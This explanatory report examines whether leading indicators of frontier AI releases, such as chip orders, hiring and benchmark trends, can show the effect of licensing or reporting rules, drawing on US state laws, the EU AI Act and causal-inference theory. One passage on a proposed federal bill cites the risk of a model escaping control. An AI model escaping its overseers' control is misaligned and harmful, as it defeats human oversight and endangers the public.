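# Predictive versus causal validity of leading indicators for AI progress

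## The indicators, the releases and the rules in question

A leading indicator of AI progress is a quantity that analysts can observe before a new model appears and use to forecast it. Examples include chip orders and job advertisements. Analysts use such indicators to estimate when the next frontier model will arrive. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. A government considering a new rule for these models, however, needs to know how the rule would change which models arrive and when.

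Suppose a laboratory switches on a new data centre in January. An analyst has watched earlier data centres start up, knows roughly how long each laboratory then took to release a model, and forecasts a new one by December. An official reads the forecast and asks how much later the model would come if the laboratory needed a licence to release it. The analyst can't answer that from the record, however good it is, because every laboratory in it released its model without a licence.

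Suppose a model is due for release on 15 December, and the licensing review takes 60 days from the day the laboratory finishes the model. A laboratory that finishes on 1 September gets its licence by 31 October, while it is still doing its own testing, and releases on 15 December. A laboratory that finishes on 1 December can't release until 30 January, 46 days late. A laboratory that expects a refusal may keep the model for its own staff and never release it. All three could have switched on identical data centres on the same day, and all three would have released on 15 December if no licence had been required. The analyst would be right about all three and still couldn't tell the official whether the licence requirement would have no effect on the release, delay it by 46 days or prevent it.

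The analyst's indicator has predictive validity, meaning that it forecasts new cases accurately while the rules stay the same. The official needs causal validity, which is how accurately an indicator, or a change in it, shows the difference between what happens under a given rule and what would have happened without it. That difference is the rule's intervention effect. Only one of the two outcomes can be observed for any one model, because the model is released either under the rule or without it. The unobserved outcome is the counterfactual.

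### What the indicators record

Compute purchases are orders for, or spending on, the chips and data centres that laboratories use to train and run models. They come early, because delivery, construction, a power connection, research runs, the main training run and testing all fall between a chip order and a release. At any point, a laboratory can also switch the chips to serving existing customers. Orders and sales approvals don't show how much computing capacity has been installed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped as of May. The laws described below count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model, rather than chips.

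The hiring indicator covers job advertisements and staff numbers. Hiring probably falls in the middle of the process, though the kind of job matters more than the number of jobs, because a laboratory needs people to build training systems well before it needs people to sell the result. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that researchers were already using firms' job data as a proxy for AI adoption, because surveys are slower and cost more. Adoption means ordinary firms using AI, so this use of job data applies to model releases only by analogy.

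Benchmark momentum is the recent rate of improvement in the best scores on standard AI tests. It is the indicator closest to release, but laboratories mostly publish scores when they release a model, so it describes the last few models and forecasters extrapolate to the next. Mishra and colleagues note that work on a single dataset can produce overfitting, in which scores rise faster than ability, and that researchers abandon easy datasets for harder ones, which breaks any long series.

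At the 2019 Stanford workshop behind that paper, the economist Susan Athey made the general case for early measures. Researchers testing an education programme cannot wait ten years to see what the pupils earn, so a short-term measure that predicts earnings is extremely useful to them. She also warned that improving the short-term measure sometimes works directly against the long-term outcome. The researchers in her example have run an experiment and want an early reading of its result, whereas the analyst watching the data centre has run no experiment. That difference matters a good deal when the official asks about a licence.

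### Three dates for one model

"Release" can mean completion, when a laboratory finishes a model internally; gated release, when selected users get access; or general release, when the model opens to the public. These dates can be far apart, as with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with a notable ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic first released it in April 2026 and announced on 2 June that it was widening access from roughly 50 organizations to 200. A forecast of "Mythos by May" would be right if it meant gated release and wrong if it meant general release.

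Rules apply at different points on this timeline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's reporting law for frontier models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, such as an outside tester, does not count. The duty to publish a report therefore generally begins at gated release, possibly months before public release. A requirement to get a licence before training could delay the model's completion and every later date.

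A rule that changes one release date may not change the others. If a government review delays gated release by 30 days and the laboratory then shortens the gated period by 30 days, the date of general release stays the same. An official would find a 30-day delay by measuring only gated release, but no effect by measuring only general release.

The completion date is the hardest of these dates for outsiders to learn. The closest the law comes to requiring its disclosure is another clause of SB 53. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so they may help the state but not outside analysts.

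A rule can change what a laboratory releases as well as when. The laboratory may keep to its planned date but release a less capable model, with certain functions switched off or dangerous requests filtered. It may also release nothing. A model that never comes out has no delay to measure, so the average delay of released models would leave out the cases where the rule had the most effect.

### Reporting rules, and a voluntary review

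A reporting rule requires a developer to tell an authority or the public about a model, but lets the developer release it without permission. A licensing rule requires the developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. As of December 2026, all American state laws on frontier models are reporting rules, and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models are mostly reporting duties too.

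SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. At or before deployment, every covered developer must publish a report giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, though no official has to read it before the model is released. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

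*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. A reporting rule might improve forecasts of release dates by giving forecasters more information, without changing the dates themselves.

New York and Illinois copied most of the Californian text and added a registration requirement that looks more like a licence. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, imposes the same bar from 1 January 2027. The statement must mainly give the company's names, addresses and principal owners. A developer that files and pays may go ahead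 without any finding on whether the model is safe. The requirement should cause little delay, but it applies from the development stage, earlier than California's reporting duty.

The governor of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but that many of its substantive duties begin in 2028.

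Developers began responding before those dates. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315 in May, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A comparison of releases before and after 1 January 2027 would therefore wrongly count some of the laws' effect in the earlier period.

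According to the same Crowell & Moring note, a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the note cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An analyst who can estimate training compute can therefore estimate which models the state laws will cover, at least while developers near the threshold have no reason to stay under it. This makes the indicator useful for predicting coverage, but it does not show what effect coverage has.

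The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models above the threshold must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. The notice can be due before the model is finished, so notification is one of the few duties that can affect a model's completion. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

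President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Mondaq reports that earlier drafts set this period at 90 days. The order does not use training compute to decide which models it covers, so an analyst's estimate of FLOP does not settle whether a model is covered.

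Participation is voluntary, so on paper this is neither a reporting rule nor a licensing rule. Section 3(c) of the order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The details that might settle the disagreement are not public. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September, or when Conner wrote in mid-October. If developers believe that skipping the review would seriously harm them, a voluntary window could delay a model as much as a compulsory one. Whether it does depends on developers' behaviour, which can be examined in the releases since June.

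| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Status in December 2026 | Text or account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Public report at or before deployment; incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | California Legislature; National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same public report; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Legislature; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
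| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same public report; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; yearly outside audit | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Greenberg Traurig |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation; above the line, notice to the Commission, evaluation and incident reports | Applies to new models since 2 August 2025 | Crowell & Moring (threshold only) |
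| Executive Order 14409 | Classified threshold of cyber capability | None; optional government access up to 30 days before gated release | Signed 2 June 2026; framework complete in August | White House; CBS News |

The administration also has an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones from that meeting requires an official's approval before a release.

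### Proposals to block a release

Several proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a new agency.

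In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it judges unsafe and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed those terms from Reuters in September, when no text was public. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under this draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

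Most of these are powers to stop a release, not licensing requirements. Licensing makes every covered model wait for approval, whereas under a power to stop, a model is released unless somebody intervenes. Most release dates may therefore hardly change, while a few models are held back for months or permanently. The average delay could be the same under both systems and would describe neither very well. Developers might also test longer to avoid an order, and government records would not show that delay.

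The November elections gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, while the presidency stays Republican. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it and may proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's would displace some of their rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The effect of a federal law on release dates is therefore relative to a world where SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 already apply, and part of that effect could come from removing some of their duties.

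## Theory: why a good forecast can misjudge a rule

Suppose an analyst has studied several dozen past releases, none of which needed a licence, and found that the number of months between a laboratory's chip order and its next release is 14, minus 2 for every doubling of computing power the order provides. The wait is 10 months after an order that provides two doublings and 8 months after one that provides three. These numbers are invented, and real releases would scatter widely around any such line.

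X is the indicator (the number of doublings), Y is the release date (in months from the order), and R is the rule (0 for no licence, 1 for a licence). The analyst has estimated P(Y | X), the probability of each release date among laboratories that bought a given number of doublings. The official wants to know P(Y | do(R = 1)), the probability of each release date if the government made every laboratory get a licence, and to compare it with P(Y | do(R = 0)).

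The word "do" marks the difference between observing something and bringing it about. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) describes a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. To work out do(R = 1), he replaces the equation that normally sets R with R = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. When R = 1 is only observed, the equation that normally sets R still applies. If officials demanded licences only for models that worried them, the licensed models would probably be ones that laboratories were already testing for longer, and comparing them with unlicensed models would make the licence appear to cause the extra testing.

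In Pearl's medical example, complete knowledge of how often a symptom and a disease occur together doesn't show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Similarly, suppose a licence has no effect on releases in one world and adds three months to each in another. Both worlds produce the same several dozen unlicensed releases on the same days, so no analysis of those releases can tell the worlds apart. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves a general version of this, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, by which observational data almost always leave questions about interventions undetermined.

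### When the indicator leaves nothing to add

An indicator X has predictive sufficiency if no other information improves the forecast of Y. Formally, P(Y | X, W) = P(Y | X), where W is everything else the analyst might look up, such as job advertisements or the laboratory's latest funding round. Funding, for example, would not improve the forecast if it affected releases only by paying for chips. Well-funded laboratories would still release sooner, but among laboratories that had bought two doublings, the rich ones would release no sooner than the poor ones.

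R was 0 in every case the analyst studied, and a variable that never changes can't improve a forecast, however large its effect would be if it did change. X would therefore be sufficient for prediction under that one set of rules whether a licence does nothing or adds three months. Its sufficiency doesn't show that the rule has no effect.

### When a forecast does give the effect of a rule

The analyst's record can still answer the official's question if two conditions hold. P(Y | X) must be the same under every rule that the official is considering, a property called invariance. And the official must know how the rule changes X. The effect of the rule on the probability of any release date y is then

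P(y | do(R = 1)) − P(y | do(R = 0)) = Σₓ P(y | x) × [P(x | do(R = 1)) − P(x | do(R = 0))].

For each possible value of the indicator, we multiply the old probability of the release date at that value by the change in how common the value is, then add up the results.

Suppose half of all laboratories now buy two doublings and release after 10 months, and half buy three and release after 8. The average time to release is 9 months. A new permit for large data centres then cuts the share buying three doublings from 50% to 20%, and does nothing else. The average becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 months, so the permit delays releases by an average of 0.6 months. The official could work this out soon after the permit took effect by counting orders, without waiting for releases. Medical researchers hope for the same kind of early answer when they use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for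 a later outcome.

The condition that is hard to meet is invariance. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) states that the probability of an outcome, given all of its direct causes, stays the same if an intervention acts on anything except the outcome itself. Economists have called this property autonomy since the 1940s. An indicator meets the standard if it captures all the direct causes of a release and the rule does not act on the release. An indicator could meet it under the data-centre permit, but not under a licence to release a model, because the licence is designed to act on the release itself.

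A causal graph helps show what can go wrong. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Chip purchases have an arrow to the release date, because more computing power shortens training. Expected demand for AI has arrows to both purchases and the release date. The rule is another point, which *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) describes as a switch between different mechanisms. The permit has an arrow only to purchases, while the licence also has one directly to the release date. An arrow means that a direct effect is possible, whereas a missing arrow is a claim that there is none, so the argument depends on the missing arrows. Invariance holds if no open route remains between the rule and the release date once the analyst knows X.

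### A review queue

The simplest failure comes from the licence's direct arrow. A laboratory buys the two doublings it would have bought anyway, then waits three months for its review and releases after 13 months instead of 10. X hasn't changed, so the formula above gives an effect of zero.

Better measurement of X would not fix this, since an analyst who knew every chip, engineer and line of code would still forecast 10 months. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) points out that when an intervention changes how the outcome itself arises, invariance generally fails even for the complete set of the outcome's direct causes.

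The official can try to add the review time stated in the law, but part of it may overlap with the laboratory's own tests, as in the earlier 60-day example. Queues can also make the wait longer than the review. If an office reviews one model a month and three laboratories apply on the same day, the last one waits three months. That delay depends on what the other two laboratories did, which an indicator measured for one laboratory doesn't capture.

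### Expected demand

Laboratories buy chips and hurry releases when they expect customers. Expected demand is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes purchases and releases move together.

Suppose a doubling of computing power, taken alone, brings a release forward by 1 month. In the past, though, each doubling came with a step up in expected demand, which led the laboratory to put more engineers on finishing the model and brought the release forward by another month. The analyst, who can't see expected demand, therefore estimates that each doubling brings the release forward by 2 months. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the standard formula for this distortion. The fitted slope equals the true slope, plus the effect of the omitted variable multiplied by how much that variable typically rises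 per unit of the indicator. Here, with negative numbers meaning an earlier release, that is −1 + (−1 × 1) = −2 months per doubling.

For forecasting, −2 is the right number as long as purchases keep following demand, because each extra doubling then signals a release two months sooner. Mukundan and colleagues argue more generally that an association that comes from a common cause can support useful forecasts within a setting, and that causal identification is needed for interventions but not for all prediction. The forecast would be wrong if a laboratory bought chips for a new reason. If a government subsidy persuaded it to buy another doubling with no change in expected demand, the release would come one month sooner, rather than the two months the analyst would have forecast.

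A confounder can also break the relation when a rule does nothing but make chips much more expensive. The laboratories that still buy three doublings will mostly be those that expect very strong demand, so they will release sooner than laboratories with three doublings used to. The old relation between doublings and release dates then no longer holds, even though the rule did not act on releases directly. Pearl illustrates the statistics with two coins that land independently. Once somebody reports that at least one shows tails, learning that the first shows heads reveals that the second shows tails. Similarly, once the analyst knows that a laboratory bought three doublings, learning that chips were expensive suggests that the laboratory expected strong demand.

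Even the data-centre permit passes the test only if there is no confounder. If expected demand drives both purchases and releases, the 0.6-month estimate is also wrong, even though the permit does not directly affect releases.

### Developers who decide differently

In the early 1970s economists used large statistical models to forecast the American economy, then ran the same models with different taxes or interest rates to compare policies. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) accepted that the forecasts were good but argued that their accuracy didn't show whether the policy comparisons were right. Lucas wrote that the features that make such a model forecast well in the short term are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". His argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

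The models he had in mind calculate next year's economy from this year's economy, the government's policy, random shocks and a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. Those numbers summarize people's decisions, such as how much of a pay rise to spend. These decisions depend on the policies people expect, so the numbers change when the policy changes.

In one of his examples, households spend a fraction k of the income they expect to last, but their actual income also includes temporary ups and downs. An economist who plots spending against actual income finds a slope of k × (variance of lasting income) ÷ (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income). If k is 0.9 and half of the variation is temporary, the slope is 0.45. If a new policy then makes almost every change in income a lasting one, the slope rises towards 0.9, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A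 simulation that still uses 0.45 would predict only about half of the true response.

The 14 and the 2 in the analyst's formula also reflect laboratories' decisions, including how polished a model must be before release and how many models to make in a year. A three-month review for every model gives laboratories a reason to make fewer. A laboratory that used to release a model every six months might merge two into a single yearly release. The record doesn't show how long a merged model takes, because no laboratory in it had a reason to merge models.

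Lucas also found evidence in the forecasters' habits. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations frequently and adjusted their forecasts by the average of their recent errors. If the numbers in the equations had been fixed, older data would have made the estimates more precise. The habits make sense if the numbers drift, and Lucas showed that a model with drifting numbers can have small errors over the next few months and unlimited errors over the long run. An analyst who refits the release trend after every new model is doing much the same thing, so a good record of predicting the next release is weak evidence about what happens under a new rule.

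Lucas concluded that policy simulations with these models could, in principle, offer "no useful information". That seems too strong as a general claim. Decisions may shift only a little when a rule changes, and economists have since tested how much they shift. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* partly fixes the problem by taking two existing models of the American economy and letting people's expectations change along with the policy. A similar model of AI releases would have to specify how a laboratory weighs the drawbacks of delay against the risk of refusal, and outsiders would have to guess much of that.

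### Measures that become targets

A second problem, unlike Lucas's, arises only when officials start to use the indicator. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which became known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. Each would distort a compute indicator differently and would need a different remedy.

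The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. Suppose officials pick for review the laboratories with the largest estimated chip purchases. Some rank at the top because they bought many chips, and others because their estimates were too high. If the errors vary as much as the true purchases do, and both follow a bell curve, a laboratory estimated at two doublings above average is on average only one doubling above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with choosing a basketball team by height alone, and describes it as the easiest variant to deal with, since an analyst who knows the typical size of the errors can correct for them.

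The extremal variant appears when officials or laboratories push the measure beyond its observed range. Even if the line fitted perfectly between one and three doublings, at seven the formula gives 14 − 2 × 7 = 0, meaning that a laboratory would release its model on the day it ordered the chips. Discounting for errors doesn't solve this, so it is sensible not to extend the line that far.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the indicator and the outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which alters the measure but not what the students have learned. A government could do the equivalent by accident if it told laboratories to stop reporting the chips they rent and report only those they own. Reported purchases would fall, but releases would continue as before.

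The adversarial variant occurs when someone's aims differ from the regulator's. A laboratory that wants to avoid a review might place its orders through a subsidiary, or keep a training run just under a legal threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. In this variant, the laboratory chooses the direction of the bias, so averaging over many laboratories won't remove it.

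*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. The paper proves that the form depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. A cap on chip purchases meant to slow releases would show the weak form if tightening it further caused no more delay, and the strong form if tightening it brought releases forward, for example because laboratories cut their safety testing to make up for lost time.

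### The licence, worked through

Several of these failures can occur together. For example, a laboratory is about to buy two doublings of computing power when the government introduces a licence with a three-month review. To recover some of that time, the laboratory buys a third doubling. Expected demand hasn't changed, so the third doubling saves only the 1 month that computing power saves by itself.

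| Situation | Doublings bought | Forecast from 14 − 2 × doublings | Actual months to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Licence, same purchase | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Licence, extra purchase | 3 | 8 | 12 |

The analyst sees three doublings and forecasts 8 months. The release actually takes 12 months, which is the original 10 plus 3 for the review, minus 1 saved by the third doubling. An official who judged the licence by the change in the forecast would conclude that it brought the release forward by 2 months, when it delayed the release by 2. Three months of this 4-month error come from the review, which the indicator doesn't capture, and 1 comes from overestimating how much time the third doubling saves.

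The analyst's earlier forecast is still useful. Before the licence was known about, the laboratory planned to buy two doublings and the formula gave 10 months. Both the plan and the formula reflected conditions without a licence, so 10 months is an estimate of the counterfactual. The actual release took 12 months, and subtracting 10 gives the right effect, a delay of 2 months. The official benefits from the analyst's predictive validity because a more accurate forecast gives a better estimate of the effect.

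This use of a forecast has limits. The official has to wait for the release, so the method can evaluate a licence but can't help decide whether to introduce one. If a chip shortage begins in the same month as the licence, the 2-month difference includes the effect of the shortage. If the forecast's typical error is 3 months, a 2-month delay for one model could also easily be chance. Averaging over nine models would reduce the typical error to 1 month, but only if the errors are independent, and a chip shortage would shift all nine errors in the same direction.

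### Action before the rule starts

The earlier forecast works only if the analyst fixes it before the laboratory reacts, and laboratories can react well before a rule takes effect. Suppose the licence requirement becomes law in June and takes effect in January, and the laboratory reacts by ordering its third doubling in July. An analyst who measures on 31 December, the day before the requirement takes effect, records three doublings and forecasts a release in 8 months. The release takes 12 months, so the analyst reports a delay of 4 months, twice the true figure.

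Laboratories may also change their release dates. A laboratory that planned to release a model in February might rush it out on 20 December to avoid the review. The early release would make unlicensed releases look faster than they normally are, and the gap in February would look like a delay, so a comparison of the two periods would count the same rushed model twice.

An analyst can remedy this by using only data from before the first credible news of the rule, but that news may have no clear date. Congress can discuss a bill for a year or more while developers' estimates of its chances rise and fall. OpenAI published its governance framework seven months before the Illinois law's start date, and may well have begun drafting it long before that. An earlier cutoff makes the baseline less likely to be affected by anticipation of the rule, but it also makes the forecast less accurate, because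 the analyst has to predict a more distant release with older data.

### Forecasts that change the release

A forecast can also change the release without any new rule, if people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In its opening example, a bank forecasts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can instead make the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers read that a road will be jammed and take another one.

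Their main tool is a function that maps each forecasting model to the outcomes that result when people act on its forecasts. They note that this amounts to a do-intervention that sets the forecasting model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that this differs from Goodhart's law because publishing the forecast is enough to change what happens next, even if nobody is optimizing the indicator.

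Suppose a model would come out after 9 months if nobody forecast anything. For each month a forecast falls below 12, officials persuade the laboratory to do half a month of extra testing. A forecast of 9 months then leads to a release after 10.5. The analyst forecasts 10.5 months for the next, similar model, which comes out after 9.75. A forecast of 9.75 for the one after that leads to a release after 10.125. The forecasts eventually settle at 10 months, which leads to one month of extra testing and a release after 10. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and prove that repeated revision reaches one if outcomes are not too sensitive to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

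If the response is abrupt, there may be no stable point. For example, officials might order an emergency review whenever the forecast is for June or earlier, and the review might delay the release to September. A June forecast would then lead to a September release, while a September forecast would trigger no review and lead to a June release. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that such problems invalidated economic forecasting altogether. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same title as the Perdomo paper, describes the reply of three other scholars, who argued that a self-consistent forecast exists in principle as long as outcomes change continuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further and shows that accurate prediction is always achievable, however forecasts influence the data, but that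 the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a forecast's effect on the outcome. In the example that settles at 10 months, every later forecast is exactly right, even though the forecasts caused a month of delay. An official who used 10 months as the estimate for a world without government involvement would be off by a month.

A forecaster can even improve their score by influencing the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. For instance, the coin might land heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, with the chance rising by 1 percentage point for every 5 points the forecast goes above that. A forecast of 75% would then be exactly right. But a forecast of 83% would have a lower average squared error, even though heads would come up only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast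 makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives a similar warning about models that doctors use to choose treatments, and recommends judging them by how they change treatment and patients' outcomes rather than by predictive performance.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

Forecasts can still be useful to governments. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone deciding during a drought whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

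They split the value of a decision into two parts. Write A for the decision, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff. A small change in A changes the payoff by

dπ/dA = ∂π/∂A + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂A).

The first term is the decision's value given the outcome, and it depends on a forecast of Y. An umbrella, for example, is worth more if it rains. The second term captures any value the decision has because it changes the outcome, which requires a causal estimate. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so ∂Y/∂A is zero and the second term disappears.

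Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it benefits only patients who live long enough afterwards. They used insurance claims from before each operation to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after it. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. In their simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to lower-risk patients who also qualified would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. This change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

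Staffing a regulator is a similar decision. Suppose an office has to read the report that developers publish with each model, and each report takes one person four months. The forecast is for three models in the spring quarter and nine in the autumn quarter. The office needs four readers for the 12 person-months of work in the spring and twelve readers for the 36 person-months in the autumn, so it should hire eight more people by September. The office doesn't need to know whether chips cause releases or merely accompany them, because hiring readers doesn't affect when a model comes out.

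The best forecasting model may leave out real causes. The statistician Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), divides forecast error into unavoidable noise, bias from using the wrong model, and variance from estimating the model on limited data. Someone who wants to explain a release tries to remove the bias. Someone who wants to predict it will accept some bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance, so a "wrong" model can predict better than the correct one. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an estimated effect of 4, give or take 10. A forecaster does well to shrink such an estimate towards zero or drop it. If the analyst had only three past cases with a government review, the estimated effect of review time would be about as uncertain, and dropping it might improve the forecasts. But the model would then omit the effect that an official considering a licence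 most needs to know.

The staffing forecast also has to hold under the rule the office enforces. If a reporting rule led developers to merge their models into fewer releases, the office would have hired too many people, although a few quarters of new data would correct the forecast. A licensing office has a harder problem because its staffing affects release dates. More reviewers would shorten the wait for approval, so ∂Y/∂A is no longer zero. The office could use a forecast of completion dates to estimate how many applications to expect, but it would need a causal estimate to work out how much sooner models would be released if it hired more reviewers.

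## Forecast records: how well the indicators predict

A forecast must be accurate to help an official plan staffing or estimate when a model would have come out without a licence. AI forecasters have had some success. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their AI textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. They add that most other attempts to forecast AI had been less effective, and the experts they surveyed ranked checking forecasts among the field's most important tasks.

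*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, found too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether forecasters' probabilities are right. The report deals with forecasts of human-level AI, most of which won't come due for years. Shorter-term forecasts, most of which concern benchmark scores, have started to come due. Forecasting a score is different from forecasting a release date, because someone could know exactly how good the best model will be in December without knowing whether a given laboratory will release its next one in October or January.

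### Testing a forecast against the past

In a backtest, an analyst makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date and compares it with what followed. Suppose the analyst starts with a cut-off date of 1 January 2024, forecasts each laboratory's next release, moves the cut-off to 1 April, forecasts again, and continues this way to the end of 2025. At each step, the analyst can refit the formula using only data from before the new cut-off. Fitting the formula once to the full two years and checking it against the same data would give smaller errors, because the formula would already have been fitted to the outcomes it was meant to predict.

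The data must also be limited to what was publicly known when the forecast was made. If a laboratory ordered chips in March and the order became public in September, a forecast dated June has to leave it out. Estimates of training compute pose the same problem because outsiders keep revising them after a model comes out.

The forecast then needs a baseline for comparison. For release dates, a sensible one is the laboratory's usual interval between releases. Suppose this baseline misses three releases by 30, 20 and 10 days, while a forecast that also uses chip orders misses them by 12, 10 and 8. The average error falls from 20 days to 10, so the chip orders improved the forecast. If the second forecast had also missed by 20 days on average, the chip orders would not have improved it, even if a 20-day error seemed small.

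Some laboratories won't have released their next model when the test ends. Leaving them out makes waits look shorter than they are, because it removes the slowest cases. The analyst should record each of these waits as at least as long as the time that has passed.

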